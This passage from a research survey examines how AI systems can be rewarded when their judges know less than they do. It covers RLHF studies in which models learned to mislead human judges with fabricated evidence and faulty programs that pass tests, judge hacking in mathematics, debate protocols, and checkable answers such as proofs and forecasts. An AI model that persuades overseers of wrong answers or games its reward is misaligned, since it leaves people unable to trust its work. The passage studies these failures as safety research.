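Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needs no judge or answer key. It favours the answer that most of the untrained model's own samples agree on, and favours "I don't know" where they disagree. On new questions, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points (out of 100) of models trained with the answer key, and they kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. Because the votes come from the model before training, an early mistake cannot grow from one round to the next as it can in the majority-reward experiments described earlier. The method protects the model's mistaken beliefs from a doubtful judge as well as it protects correct ones.

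### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A judge who knows less than the system can also err by accepting wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then had people judge the models' work. Judges had three minutes to assess each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to assess each program. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The table also shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

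| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote.

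In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause of these results. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer, and that the reward models did not see the passages at all. When a model cannot find the right answer and its reward model cannot identify it, the model can do little to increase its reward except sound more persuasive.

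They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, so training no longer favoured persuasion over truth. They did not repeat the human judgements or the other two experiments, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible. Their critique weakens the claim that ordinary training on human approval favours persuasion over truth. The original setup still resembles a situation where a judge lacks the decisive evidence, although the model usually lacked it too.

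Later experiments with AI judges found the same pattern without this flaw. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding solutions approved by judges that had no answer key. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 combinations of model and judge gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy. Training the larger model on true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards were at least partly responsible for its lack of progress under the judges.

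The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted one solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Within each model family, larger judges were harder to fool. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy stayed at 33% while acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%.

Requiring several judges to agree did not solve the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on the lowest of three judges' scores learned to satisfy all three. The panel accepted 73.3% of the model's wrong answers after training, up from 41.2%, while the model's accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted wrong answers more often.

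### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to help a judge who can't assess an answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and the judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

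In early experiments, debate helped when debaters could quote a text the judge could not see, but often did little when everyone had the same information. The advantage may therefore have come partly from giving the judge missing evidence.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people as judges, on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half of the judges held a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

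| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people, although their 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Discussing the question after the debate did not help people, and combining their separate votes worked better.

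Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In seven-member panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the corresponding rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. A developer who settles disputed labels by discussion among identical AI judges could therefore lose correct minority answers that a mixed panel would keep.

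*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit for people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. In both studies, the correct answer was generally the one that experts already accept, so the experiments show that debate can help laypeople recognize an established fact but don't show that it can help experts correct a mistake they share.

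Style can also sway the judges of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or repeated early impressions. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

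When an AI system judges the debate, the critic needs to be better than the judge at spotting errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them.

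Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. Debate is therefore useful against persuasive errors but helps less when the judge would have rejected a correct answer. The result for one pairing was somewhat encouraging, as Claude Opus 4.5 initially tended to reject solutions, and the main change was that it accepted more of the correct ones.

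Google DeepMind researchers have since used debate as a training reward (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training on true answers reached a peak of 77.3%.

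The critic needed a 150-word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, including those the solver had answered correctly. On a medical question, a critic defending a mistaken consensus could quote guidelines and textbooks, so a judge who trusts quotations might reject a correct answer more firmly after the debate than before it.

### Why leniency admits both kinds of answer

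To reduce the penalty on correct dissent, a developer could ask judges to be more lenient. But a weak overseer can't easily tell a correct dissenting answer from a persuasive false one, so leniency raises the reward for both. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 60% of correct dissenting answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 7 of a model's 100 dissenting answers are correct, as in the earlier example of deference to experts, the judge accepts about 4 correct answers and 37 wrong ones. If a much more capable model gets 50 right, the judge accepts 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

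The right amount of leniency therefore depends on how often the system is right when it disagrees, which a weak overseer has trouble measuring. Training can also change how much leniency is right. If it makes wrong answers persuasive enough that the judge accepts 65% of them, the more capable model's accepted answers would include about 33 wrong ones and 30 correct ones.

Judges already accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the first kind of mistake made up about 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges. Their other errors included rejecting correct mathematical solutions that used uncommon notation or unusual derivations.

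Some methods for keeping judges from being persuaded by wrong answers would increase the penalty on dissent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge that committed to its own answer before assessing the model's accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also found that answering first made judges better at rejecting wrong answers with plausible explanations. This works when the judge can solve the problem, but a judge who shares the consensus error would commit to the wrong answer and then have a stronger reason to reject the right one. Peer prediction with a weak predictor, described in the previous section, does not require a verdict, but shared mistakes also cause problems for it.

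Lang and Forré suggest interpreting a rater's score in light of what the rater believes. In their model, a score is the sum of each believed effect multiplied by how much the rater values it. Suppose a doctor in 2001 deducts 10 points from advice to feed an infant peanut, because the doctor thinks it will cause one allergy. Then

−10 = 1 × value of an allergy

so the doctor values an allergy at −10. If the advice actually prevents one allergy, its effect is −1, and the corrected score is (−1) × (−10) = +10. The doctor's goal stays the same, and only the factual error changes.

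For this calculation, the developer must know both what the doctor believes and what peanut really does. Lang and Forré prove conditions under which a rater's values can be recovered from such scores, and tentatively propose using language models to represent raters' beliefs. Their method could help when a system or a later trial has shown what the facts are, but it can't detect a mistaken consensus by itself.

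### Where a check replaces opinion

In some fields, a judge can verify an answer they could not have found. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Mathematicians generally expected him to be right, although the best upper limit they had proved, proportional to n^(4/3), did not rule out arrangements with far more pairs.

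In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved that he was wrong. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Their profession had expected the opposite result, but that expectation did not affect their check of whether each step followed from the one before. A reward based on a poll of mathematicians in April would have penalized the correct answer, while one based on checking the proof would have favoured it.

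The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map must have a polynomial inverse.

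By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To confirm it, a checker can calculate the determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output, which no map with an inverse can do. Even a weak overseer with algebra software could reward such an answer correctly, whereas the unit distance proof needed expert readers.

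Forecasts can also be checked against actual outcomes, which no opinion can influence, although these may take months or years to arrive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Good forecasters can still share a mistake. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI had solved one by November. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 5% earns a penalty of 0.90, while a dissenting forecast of 30% earns 0.49. A reward for agreeing with leading forecasters would have favored the 5% forecast. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so a reward based on outcomes needs many questions.

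Outcomes can't settle every question. A conditional forecast, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget, can be scored only if the city makes the cut. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still rate them below the best human forecasters on such questions. Causal questions are even harder to settle, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results.

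Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment, but a randomized trial can estimate a treatment's average effect. Trials are much less practical for rare diseases, the effects of a diet over 40 years, or harms that doctors could not ethically risk causing. They also can't establish why a particular patient recovered. Historians can't rerun a war to test an explanation of its causes, and economists can rarely rerun a national policy. In the design of scientific experiments, a full check may mean running the experiment, and Elasky and colleagues note that developers still rely heavily on expert labels and AI ratings.
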